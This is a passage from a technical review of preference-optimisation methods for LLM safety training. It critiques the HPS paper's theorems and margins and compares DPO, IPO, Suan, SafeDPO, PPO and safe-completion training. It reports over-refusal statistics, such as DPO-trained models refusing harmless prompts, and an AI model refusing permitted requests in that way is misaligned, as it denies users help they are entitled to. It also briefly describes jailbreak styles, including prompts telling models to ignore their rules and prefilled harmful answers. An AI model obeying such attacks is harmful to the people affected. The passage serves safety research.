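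Zou and colleagues introduce $\gamma$ as a number above 1, but in their experiments they raised it in steps from −5 to 5 during training. When $\gamma$ is negative, HPS mostly draws the worst answers. The schedule is therefore a curriculum that moves from easy comparisons to hard ones, and HPS favours hard answers only later in training. The published comparisons don't include a fixed $\gamma$ or any other schedule, so they don't isolate the benefit of hard answers.

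Suppose the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and the three others are another refusal with a score of 2, a partly harmful answer with a score of 1, and full instructions with a score of 0. The table gives the probability that HPS draws each one.

| $\gamma$ | Another refusal | Partly harmful answer | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| −2.5 | 0.6% | 7.5% | 91.8% |
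| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2.5 | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

The model learns to avoid the dangerous instructions mainly while $\gamma$ is negative. Once HPS focuses on hard answers, it mostly compares one refusal with another. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs of this kind made models comply more often.

Zou and colleagues motivate HPS with a different kind of case, in which the hardest response contains malicious content. Such cases are probably uncommon in their training data. A preference-trained chat model wrote the 100 extra answers per prompt, and the second-ranked one is likely to be good and harmless. Reward scores measure overall quality, so an answer that scores close to the preferred one isn't necessarily subtly harmful.

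Zou and colleagues note in an appendix that a prompt may have several valid answers. Their extension adds a separate HPS loss for each one, weighted by importance, but the main HPS experiments use a single preferred answer. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) includes multiple preferred answers in its core method, which contrasts a set of preferred responses with a set of dispreferred ones.

By contrast, LiPO-λ gives more weight to pairs with a large quality difference, and an optional version of PRO penalises an answer more heavily the further its score falls below the better one's. Song and colleagues reason that an answer only slightly worse than the best deserves only a slight penalty. This seems the more cautious choice for safety, because it puts little weight on differences between refusals of nearly equal quality and concentrates on clearly bad answers. Zou and colleagues discuss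 both methods but don't include LiPO-λ in their experiments, so there is no direct comparison.

### A required margin hidden in the loss

When HPS draws one dispreferred answer $y_s$, the sum in its loss reduces to a single term:

$$L_{\mathrm{HPS}}=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1}+(n-1)e^{\hat r_s}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_1-\hat r_s-\ln(n-1)\big)$$

This is the DPO loss with an offset, as in SafeDPO, except that the offset applies to every pair. For $n=100$, the offset is $\ln 99\approx4.6$, which at $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a gap of 46 between the changes in the two log-probabilities.

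The factor $n-1$ makes sense when the loss averages over many answers, because it turns the average back into a sum. With one sampled answer and $n = 100$, it acts as if the model had to beat 99 copies of that answer. One equation in the HPS paper also multiplies the sampled answer by its weight $q_s$. Under that equation, the offset is $\ln((n-1)q_s)$, which is zero if all the weights are equal and approaches 4.6 if one answer has nearly all the weight. The proof of the paper's first theorem uses $\ln(n-1)$, without the weight.

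A larger offset could widen the margin even if the negatives are no better. When the margin on a training pair reaches 3, the pair's weight is 0.05 under ordinary DPO, 0.17 under HPS with $n=5$, and 0.83 with $n=100$, so HPS keeps widening the margin long after DPO has almost stopped. Zou and colleagues varied the number of answers on HH-RLHF, which allows a rough check. They report the margin without the factor $\beta$.

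| Answers per prompt | Offset, $\ln(n-1)$ | Starting weight under HPS | Test margin, pairwise DPO | Test margin, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.166 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.227 | 0.822 |
| 50 | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.279 | 1.645 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.349 | 2.723 |

The margin grows with the offset, but not in proportion. Going from 5 to 20 answers raises the offset by 1.56 and the margin by 0.22, while going from 50 to 100 raises the offset by 0.71 and the margin by 1.08. With more answers, the reward model can also choose a better preferred answer, and the dispreferred ones include closer rivals to it, so the offset is not the only thing that changes. The higher starting weight probably matters little in itself, because AdamW, the optimiser Zou and colleagues used, largely cancels a uniform change in the size of the updates, and how slowly the weights fade is more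 important.

Their results at different values of $\beta$ also fit the offset explanation. At $\beta=0.25$, HPS's margin was only 0.06 higher than pairwise DPO's, and both were below zero. At $\beta=1$, HPS's margin was slightly lower. The change in log-probability that the offset requires falls from 46 at $\beta=0.1$ to 4.6 at $\beta=1$, so the offset's effect should shrink as $\beta$ grows. But a larger $\beta$ also holds both models closer to the reference model, which could also narrow the gap between them.

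Running ordinary DPO with a fixed offset of 4.6 would help show how much of HPS's gain comes from hard sampling. If DPO reached the same margin as HPS, hard sampling would explain little of the gain.

### What the theorems establish

Zou and colleagues support HPS with three theorems. They assume that the reward function and its first and second derivatives with respect to the model's parameters are bounded, and that the ideal parameters lie within a fixed distance of zero.

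The first theorem concerns how much data each method needs. Let $m$ be the number of prompts, $d$ the number of parameters and $\alpha_0$ the largest possible size of a reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones is at most

$$C_1\big(2+(n-1)e^{2\alpha_0}+e^{-2\alpha_0}\big)\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for HPS, apart from a correction term that shrinks faster as $m$ grows, and at most

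$$C_2\,n^2e^{4\alpha_0}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for the Plackett-Luce loss. The bound for HPS grows like $n/\sqrt m$ and the bound for Plackett-Luce like $n^2/\sqrt m$. Zou and colleagues conclude that HPS learns more from the same data.

Comparing these two upper bounds doesn't show that HPS learns faster than the Plackett-Luce method, because the actual error of the Plackett-Luce method could still be lower. Proving that HPS is faster would require a lower bound on the Plackett-Luce error that exceeds the upper bound for HPS.

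There is also a reason to expect the opposite if raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under that model, choosing the best answer is the first step of a ranking, and the later steps give more information about the same rewards. Standard statistical theory therefore implies that fitting the full ranking is at least as accurate as fitting the first choice alone, once there is enough data. The two proofs don't conflict because they make different assumptions about the raters. The proof for the ranking loss assumes Plackett-Luce choices, while the proof for HPS assumes that the preferred answer wins with a probability given by a simplified version of the HPS loss itself.

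The bounds are also too loose to describe the experiment. Even the small set of add-on parameters that Zou and colleagues trained would number in the millions, far more than the prompts in either dataset. Both bounds get worse as $n$ rises, so taken literally they imply that fewer answers per prompt are better, yet HPS had its widest margin with 100 answers.

The second theorem states that the HPS loss approaches a worst-case loss as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. The worst case is the dispreferred answer with the highest implicit reward under the model being trained. But HPS takes its weights from an external reward model, so a large $\gamma$ selects the dispreferred answer with the highest score from that model, which may be a different one. The proof works only if both models rank the same dispreferred answer first.

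The third theorem concerns the worst-case loss as $n$ goes to infinity. In this limit, the best parameters maximise the margin between the preferred response and its closest rival. This is correct but doesn't distinguish HPS from ordinary DPO, whose loss on the same two responses also always falls as their margin grows. Zou and colleagues add that the result guarantees much less harmful generation. In explaining the margin, they say that widening it makes the dispreferred response less likely if the preferred response's reward stays fixed, but their guarantee omits this condition. Training doesn't keep that reward fixed, so the margin can widen while a harmful response becomes more likely.

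### Results on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF

Zou and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama3-8B. They scored the 100 generated answers per prompt with one reward model and used another to judge the trained models' output. The pairwise version of DPO used the best and worst answers, and the ranking version used all 100. All three methods in the table use $\beta=0.1$.

| | Pairwise DPO | DPO on full rankings | HPS |
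|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, margin | 0.349 | −0.795 | 2.723 |
| HH-RLHF, reward of output | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, margin | −5.441 | −6.852 | −5.359 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reward of output | 0.417 | 0.412 | 0.407 |
| Training time, GPU hours | 62.8 | 168.4 | 64.4 |

On HH-RLHF, HPS had a much wider margin than the other methods, but its outputs received the same reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which bears more directly on safety, its margin barely differed from pairwise DPO's and its reward was lower, close to the starting model's 0.406.

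The negative margins are more troubling than the small differences between them. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF with either pairwise DPO or HPS reduced the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one by a factor of more than 200. The reference model itself has a margin of zero, so it would score better than both trained models on the measure that Zou and colleagues use for the rejection of harmful content.

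Zou and colleagues also combined HPS with four other ways of defining the implicit reward. On HH-RLHF, HPS improved on the pairwise version of each, but by much less than with DPO. These gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.88. They summarise the HH-RLHF results as an average improvement of 89%, but many of the margins are negative or close to zero, where a percentage change has little meaning.

Fine-tuning with HPS took 62% less time than fine-tuning on full rankings, and hardly more than fine-tuning on pairs. These figures exclude the work of generating and scoring 100 answers per prompt. Zou and colleagues say the shorter training time confirms their first theorem, but that theorem concerns how many prompts a method needs, not how long it takes to process them.

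### What people and a judge model preferred

The best evidence that HPS improves a model's answers comes from direct comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated responses for correctness, helpfulness, safety and clarity, and Zou and colleagues counted how often the response from the HPS-trained model received the higher rating.

| HPS compared with | HH-RLHF, wins | HH-RLHF, losses | PKU-SafeRLHF, wins | PKU-SafeRLHF, losses |
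|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 63.9% | 13.2% | 67.1% | 5.2% |
| Pairwise DPO | 58.7% | 13.6% | 56.1% | 11.2% |
| DPO on full rankings | 57.6% | 13.9% | 57.7% | 10.4% |

Excluding ties, HPS beat pairwise DPO in more than four-fifths of comparisons on each dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the reward model's scores, which were equal for the two methods on HH-RLHF and higher for pairwise DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. The two evaluations may measure different qualities, but Zou and colleagues don't explain the disagreement.

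Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts, 15 from each dataset, on a scale from 1 to 5. HPS averaged 3.93, pairwise DPO 3.82, training on full rankings 3.69 and the SFT model 3.63. The judge model ranked them in the same order, but HPS's lead of 0.11 over pairwise DPO is small for 30 prompts, and the paper gives no margin of error.

Neither comparison isolates harm. Safety was one of four criteria, and the published scores combine all four, so a clearer or more helpful answer could win without being safer. Zou and colleagues also sampled five responses per method and reported the highest-scoring one for each metric. That is suitable for testing how good a model can be, but it leaves out the worst responses, which determine how dangerous the model is.

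Neither the main results nor the appendices include a count of harmful outputs, a refusal rate or an attack success rate, and no classifier labelled the responses as safe or unsafe. The claim that HPS reduces harmful content is based on the margin.

### When the margin and the output disagree

Zou and colleagues also trained models on one dataset and tested them with prompts from the other. A model trained on HH-RLHF had an even wider margin on PKU-SafeRLHF. They took this as evidence that the safety gains of HPS transfer well, but the results from all the combinations together suggest a different reading.

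| Trained on | Tested on | Margin, pairwise DPO | Margin, HPS | Reward of output, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 0.349 | 2.723 | 0.430 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | −5.053 | −4.816 | 0.438 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.346 | 5.725 | 0.407 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.441 | −5.359 | 0.407 |

The sign of the margin depends on the training dataset, not on whether the test set matches it. Models trained on HH-RLHF have positive margins on both datasets, and models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF have negative margins on both. The output's reward doesn't track the margin. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, two HPS models have the same reward even though their margins are 11 points apart. On HH-RLHF prompts, the model with the negative margin has the higher reward.

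Length could explain part of this pattern. The paper also reports a second margin, which subtracts 0.01 for every token by which the preferred response is longer than the dispreferred one. The difference between the two margins implies that preferred responses are longer by an average of about 61 tokens in the PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs and about 68 in HH-RLHF. If training makes every token of the test responses slightly less likely, the longer response's log-probability falls more. A fall of 0.09 per token over 61 extra tokens would produce a margin of about −5.5, even if the model had learned nothing about which response is better. Similarly, a small rise per token would produce a positive margin. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length would test this explanation.

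The same arithmetic shows that the published figures are inconsistent. The length correction depends only on the test pairs, so it should be identical for every model tested on the same dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it is 0.61 for most models but negative for DPO on full rankings. Some entries must therefore come from different test pairs or contain errors, so the smaller differences between methods are unreliable.

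The labels are another possible cause. Zou and colleagues don't specify whether the helpfulness or the harmlessness label determines the preferred response in their PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs. If they used the helpfulness label, some preferred responses are the more harmful ones, and a negative margin could mean that the model had become safer. The rankings used in training also came from a reward model and may have differed from the annotators' labels.

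HPS may have made the dispreferred responses more likely, although it was meant to suppress them. Zou and colleagues report a divergence from the reference model, measured on the preferred responses in the HH-RLHF test set, of 11.8 for HPS and 8.5 for pairwise DPO. They don't explain how they calculated it, but a common estimate is the average change in log-probability. If they used that, subtracting the margins shows that the average log-probability of the dispreferred responses also rose, by about 9.0 under HPS and 8.1 under pairwise DPO, even though HPS had the wider margin.

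## What tests of harmful output show

Unlike Zou and colleagues, several research groups have counted how often models trained with DPO and related methods produce harmful output. Some of their results contradict the claim that direct methods handle harmful content poorly.

### Eleven losses on one model

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) used eleven direct losses to train a version of Falcon 11B that was already fine-tuned for conversation. The training data was 47,077 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the less harmful response in each pair marked as preferred.

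The main test was ALERT, a benchmark with about 14,000 plain harmful prompts and 31,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts add misleading text before or after a request, alter its words, or tell the model to ignore its rules. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, judged the responses. The best loss functions raised the share of safe responses across both sets of prompts from 57.64% to 99.90%.

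The table shows seven of the eleven losses, with scores on IFEval (following explicit instructions) and MATH (mathematics problems) as checks on general ability.

| Method | Safe responses, plain prompts | Attack success, adversarial prompts | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.4% | 45.6% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| ORPO | 66.4% | 33.1% | – | – |
| NCA | 98.0% | 3.5% | 37.1% | 1.5% |
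| KTO | 98.7% | 1.1% | 36.3% | 0.1% |
| DPO | 99.3% | 1.0% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| SLiC | 99.8% | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.2% |
| Robust DPO | 99.9% | 0.06% | 38.7% | 0.2% |
| IPO | 99.9% | 0.07% | 27.4% | 0.5% |

The only clear failure was Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT on the preferred response with a comparison of odds and uses no reference model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) compares the preferred and dispreferred responses and adds terms for the implicit reward of each.

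Ordinary DPO did well, but not as well as robust DPO or IPO. On 14,000 plain prompts, its score corresponds to about 100 unsafe responses, compared with about 20 for each of the other two. The difference was larger on prompts that told the model to ignore its rules, where attacks succeeded 3.05% of the time against DPO and 0.01% of the time against robust DPO and IPO.

Robust DPO assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the preference labels are the wrong way round. If $m$ is the reward margin, its loss gives a pair the weight

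$$w=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, Robust DPO's weight starts at 0.625 and never falls below 0.125, whereas DPO's weight shrinks toward zero. Robust DPO therefore keeps widening the margin after DPO has almost stopped. This may explain its lead, since Zhao and colleagues attributed weak refusals to DPO's shrinking weight.

But IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) did equally well with a loss that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one:

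$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\kappa}\right)^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the target gap between the two changes in log-probability. With $\kappa=0.1$, the target is 5, and training narrows the gap if it grows larger.

Alami and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1. They gave the models non-toxic prompts along with a system prompt that encouraged toxicity, sampled 25 responses to each and kept the most toxic one. These responses averaged 0.88 for the starting model and no more than 0.25 for the models trained with robust DPO and IPO.

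Alami and colleagues warn in their conclusion of a loss of general ability, "particularly in mathematical tasks", but the starting model solved only 1.2% of the MATH problems, so its score could hardly fall. IPO's 11-point drop on IFEval is more serious. Most of the other scores stayed close to the starting model's. Alami and colleagues recommend NCA as the best balance between safety and general ability, although robust DPO was much safer and matched the starting model on IFEval.

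These results show that a single preference loss can nearly eliminate harmful responses to a large set of prompts. But a model that refused every request would score 100% on ALERT, and the study has no over-refusal test to check whether the models would still answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared direct losses with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DPO was meant to replace. The paper was presented at a student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. All the models started from the same LLaMA-7B model after SFT on general instructions. The preference data combined 9,686 general examples with 10,796 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and every safety pair had one safe and one unsafe response.

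Llama-3.1-70B judged whether responses to harmful prompts were harmful, and it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time. The next table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. Training included prompts like those in PKU-SafeRLHF, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor tested the models on unfamiliar data. "Best of 16" means that the SFT model wrote 16 responses and PPO's reward model picked one, with no further training.

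| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO gave fewer harmful answers than PPO on two of the three test sets. On DataAdvisor, PPO gave four fewer harmful answers per 1,000, so Janiak and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say DPO did best on every safety dataset. ORPO looked acceptable on familiar prompts but complied with nearly half of the DataAdvisor prompts. The researchers suspect its SFT term is responsible, since the SFT model also generalised badly.

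The comparison depends on how much each method could change the model. Janiak and colleagues set PPO's penalty to keep the trained model's divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that level. They describe no such limit for DPO. A less restricted PPO might have given fewer harmful answers but more refusals, so the table doesn't show that DPO is safer in general.

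DPO's advantage also didn't carry over to a second model, Qwen2. When trained with DPO, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 42.4% of BeaverTails prompts and 42.1% of DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 16.9% and 15.8% when trained with KTO. The Qwen2 experiment did not include PPO.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement learning method Safe RLHF gave safe responses more often than DPO trained on harmlessness labels. The data may explain the difference. Many of the DPO model's training pairs contained two unsafe responses, while Safe RLHF's cost model also had a safety label for each response. In Janiak and colleagues' study, by contrast, each safety pair used to train DPO identified the safe response. SafeDPO, which also learns from safety labels, did at least as well as Safe RLHF without reinforcement learning. The information in the labels therefore seems to matter at least as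 much as the choice between a direct loss and reinforcement learning.

DPO did have a clear drawback in the workshop study, because it made answers longer. The judge rated its answers to familiar general prompts at least as concise as the reference answers 43% of the time, against 62% for PPO. But when the DPO model declined a harmful request, it was more likely to explain the danger or suggest an alternative.

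False refusals were rare for both methods. On three sets of ordinary instructions, DPO refused at most 2.2% of the prompts and PPO at most 5.2%. However, few of those prompts would have resembled a dangerous request.

### A loss designed to refuse less

*Suan* tests for over-refusal directly. It proposes a loss, also called Suan, that should keep most of DPO's safety without making a model refuse harmless requests:

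$$L_{\mathrm{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The main experiments use $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The first term compares the plain log-probabilities of the two responses, without subtracting the reference model's. Its weight in the gradient is

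$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\right)$$

If the two responses are equally likely, the weight is 0.27. Once the preferred response is ahead by 5 in log-probability, the weight is 0.0025, so training on that pair almost stops. If the dispreferred response is well ahead, the weight is close to 1. The method therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, whereas DPO weights pairs only by how the model has changed from the reference model.

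The second term pulls both responses back towards their original probabilities. $\log\cosh$ is zero when a response is as likely as it is under the reference model, and grows as the response becomes more or less likely than that. The pull on each log-probability is at most $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 in the main experiments.

The two terms eventually balance. Suppose a harmful response's log-probability starts 20 above the preferred one's, and training can change each response independently. The loss is lowest when the preferred response's log-probability has risen by 11 and the harmful one's has fallen by 11, which leaves the preferred response only about seven times as likely as the harmful one. DPO has no balance point like this, so it can push the harmful response much further down. The balance should limit likelihood displacement, but it also limits how much the loss suppresses harmful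 answers.

Response length affects the weight too. A short refusal is often far more likely than a long harmful answer, so the pair starts with a weight near zero and the model learns little from it. This may partly explain why Suan makes models refuse less.

### What Suan measured

The experiments used eight pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo families. Each model went through SFT on Alpaca, then one pass of preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The DPO baseline used pairs built from the safety labels.

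Attack success rates come from four sets of harmful prompts. The table gives averages of the published rates over the eight models.

| Method | Malicious Instruct | HarmBench | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.7% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| IPO | 25.4% | 26.3% | 22.6% | 29.9% |
| Suan | 13.8% | 11.6% | 11.2% | 10.1% |
| DPO | 9.7% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| SafeDPO | 3.2% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

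DPO had a lower attack success rate than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, although *Suan* claims "superior safety alignment". On average, harmful prompts succeeded about twice as often against Suan as against DPO.

The case for Suan is based on the other tests. The next table shows how often the models refused harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, again averaged over all eight. Answer quality is the mean score on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, where the model Flow-Judge rated responses from 1 to 5. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

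| Method | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Answer quality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 | 59.0% |
| IPO | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 | 58.3% |
| Suan | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 | 57.7% |
| DPO | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 | 54.6% |
| SafeDPO | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 | 49.9% |

Models trained with DPO refused nearly a third of the OR-Bench prompts, while the SFT models refused 2%. One of these prompts asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The DPO version of Mistral said that this was illegal, and the SafeDPO version also declined. The Suan version gave general steps, including testing on an isolated machine.

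SafeDPO's low attack success rates should be read with more caution than DPO's, because some models trained with SafeDPO could no longer write useful answers. The Gemma-2 model scored 2.13 for quality on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 33.2%. A model that writes nonsense gives no dangerous instructions, so a low rate doesn't mean that it learned to refuse. *Suan* marks such results as irrelevant to safety. The Falcon-3 model largely kept its quality on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and still had attack success rates between 1.1% and 6.4%.

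The learning rate could explain part of the damage. All methods used the same rate, but SafeDPO's offset keeps its weights high for longer than the other losses do, so a rate that suits Suan may be too high for SafeDPO.

### Displacement and the value of beta

*Suan* tracked the probability of preferred responses while training Gemma-2. That probability fell sharply under DPO and SafeDPO but stayed much closer to its value under the reference model with Suan. This is consistent with the purpose of the second term in Suan's loss, but a result from one model isn't enough to show that displacement caused the over-refusal or the loss of quality. The probability lost by the preferred refusals may have gone to other refusals.

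The paper then varied $\beta$ on Llama-3.1. At $\beta=0.01$, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed, so its attack success rate was meaningless as a measure of safety. At this setting, the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities must be ten times as wide as at $\beta=0.1$ to shrink a pair's weight by the same amount.

With DPO and SafeDPO, changing $\beta$ did not predictably control how far the trained model moved from the reference model. With Suan, a larger $\beta$ always kept the model closer to the reference, and quality stayed high at every value tested. This would make Suan easier to tune.

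### How reliable the Suan results are

The comparison favours Suan in one respect, because the paper chose Suan's settings through its own experiments but ran the baselines with the default settings from their original papers. It chose $\tau$ by testing Llama-3.1 on AlpacaEval, Malicious Instruct and XSTest, which also appear in the final comparison. The effect is probably small, since attack success on Malicious Instruct ranged only from 9.8% to 12.3% for $\tau$ between 0.5 and 3.

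An additional experiment, which trained the models on HH-RLHF instead and measured quality on AlpacaEval, has a stranger problem. For each method, the scores of all eight models match, to two decimal places, their PKU-SafeRLHF scores multiplied by a single constant. The constant is 0.88 for DPO, 0.90 for IPO, 0.84 for SafeDPO and 0.92 for Suan. Separate training runs would not produce this pattern. It may come from an error in preparing the table, but the paper doesn't explain it, so the other results also need independent confirmation.

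The paper doesn't name the judge used to measure attack success rates either. It acknowledges that Suan was not tested against adversarial jailbreaks, compared with reinforcement learning, or tried on reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. The models received the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench without the jailbreak attacks that are often used with those benchmarks.

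### Why IPO looks safe in one study and weak in another

IPO was among the safest methods on Falcon 11B, but in *Suan* it removed less than half of the harmful responses. Its attack success rates there were 9.9% to 11.8% on Llama-3.1, close to Suan's, but 32.3% to 36.3% on Gemma-2.

The target gap is one possible explanation. IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches the target, so a low target could leave an unsafe model largely unchanged. A high target would suppress harmful answers more strongly but could do more damage to the model's other abilities, which would fit IPO's low IFEval score in the Falcon study. The training data and starting models also differed, so the results don't establish that the target gap was the cause. They do show that the choice of loss is a poor predictor of safety unless its settings are also known.

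### How the verdict depends on the measure

DPO greatly reduced harmful output on plainly worded harmful prompts in the Falcon study, the LLaMA-7B comparison and *Suan*. All three started with models that often complied with such requests. Their results therefore don't contradict Razin and colleagues, who found that DPO on pairs of similar refusals made models with existing safety training refuse less.

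How well a DPO-trained model resists an attack depends on the kind of attack. Only 1% of ALERT's adversarial prompts succeeded against the Falcon model trained with DPO, but Zhao and colleagues' DPO version of Llama-3 complied in 21% of cases when given the opening of a harmful answer. ALERT's attacks change the user's prompt but don't supply any of the model's response. Its prompts are also fixed in advance, so they don't test how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

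DPO looks much worse if over-refusal counts too. The figures in *Suan* allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suan gave about 5.6 more harmful answers than DPO per 100 harmful prompts, but about 28 fewer refusals per 100 harmless prompts in OR-Bench. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, DPO would be the better choice only for a developer who considers one harmful answer worse than about five needless refusals. If harmless prompts were ten times as common, the threshold would be about 50 refusals.

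A developer might accept that trade-off to prevent instructions on building a weapon but not to prevent mildly offensive jokes. Attack success rates normally count each as one failure, so they aren't enough to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

DPO doesn't have to cause over-refusal. Over-refusal stayed near zero in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and rose only slightly in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's. In *Suan*, all the preference pairs came from a safety dataset, so the preference training included few examples in which answering a dangerous-sounding question was correct. Adding such examples might reduce over-refusal without a new loss function.

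### Rewarding answers that are safe and useful

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid the choice between refusing and complying by training a model to give as much help as it safely can. OpenAI used this method in GPT-5.

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, which is a problem when a question is "dual-use", meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed technical instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question sounded neutral, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

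Safe-completion training starts with SFT on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own responses with two reward models. One gives a safety score $s$ and the other a helpfulness score $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

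Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards under OpenAI's method are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is, whereas enough helpfulness can always make up for harm in Constrained DPO's combined score. Helpfulness can still outweigh a minor violation under OpenAI's reward, because a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 would get a higher reward than the bare refusal.

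The researchers tested the method in two comparisons. The controlled comparison used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, training data and general ability in addition to safety training. Each model answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe under OpenAI's policies and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

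In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

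Three to five people compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, as a check that didn't rely on the company's own policies or automatic judge.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers' ratings also suggest that the remaining failures were less serious. The share of responses they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third with safe-completion training in the controlled comparison, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's.

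Yuan and colleagues also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point. The judge rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's, a difference that an ordinary attack success rate would not show.

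The study's controlled comparison is between different training rewards. The baseline models also learned through reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning handles harmful content better than DPO. A developer could use the same product of helpfulness and safety to choose preferred responses for DPO, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.
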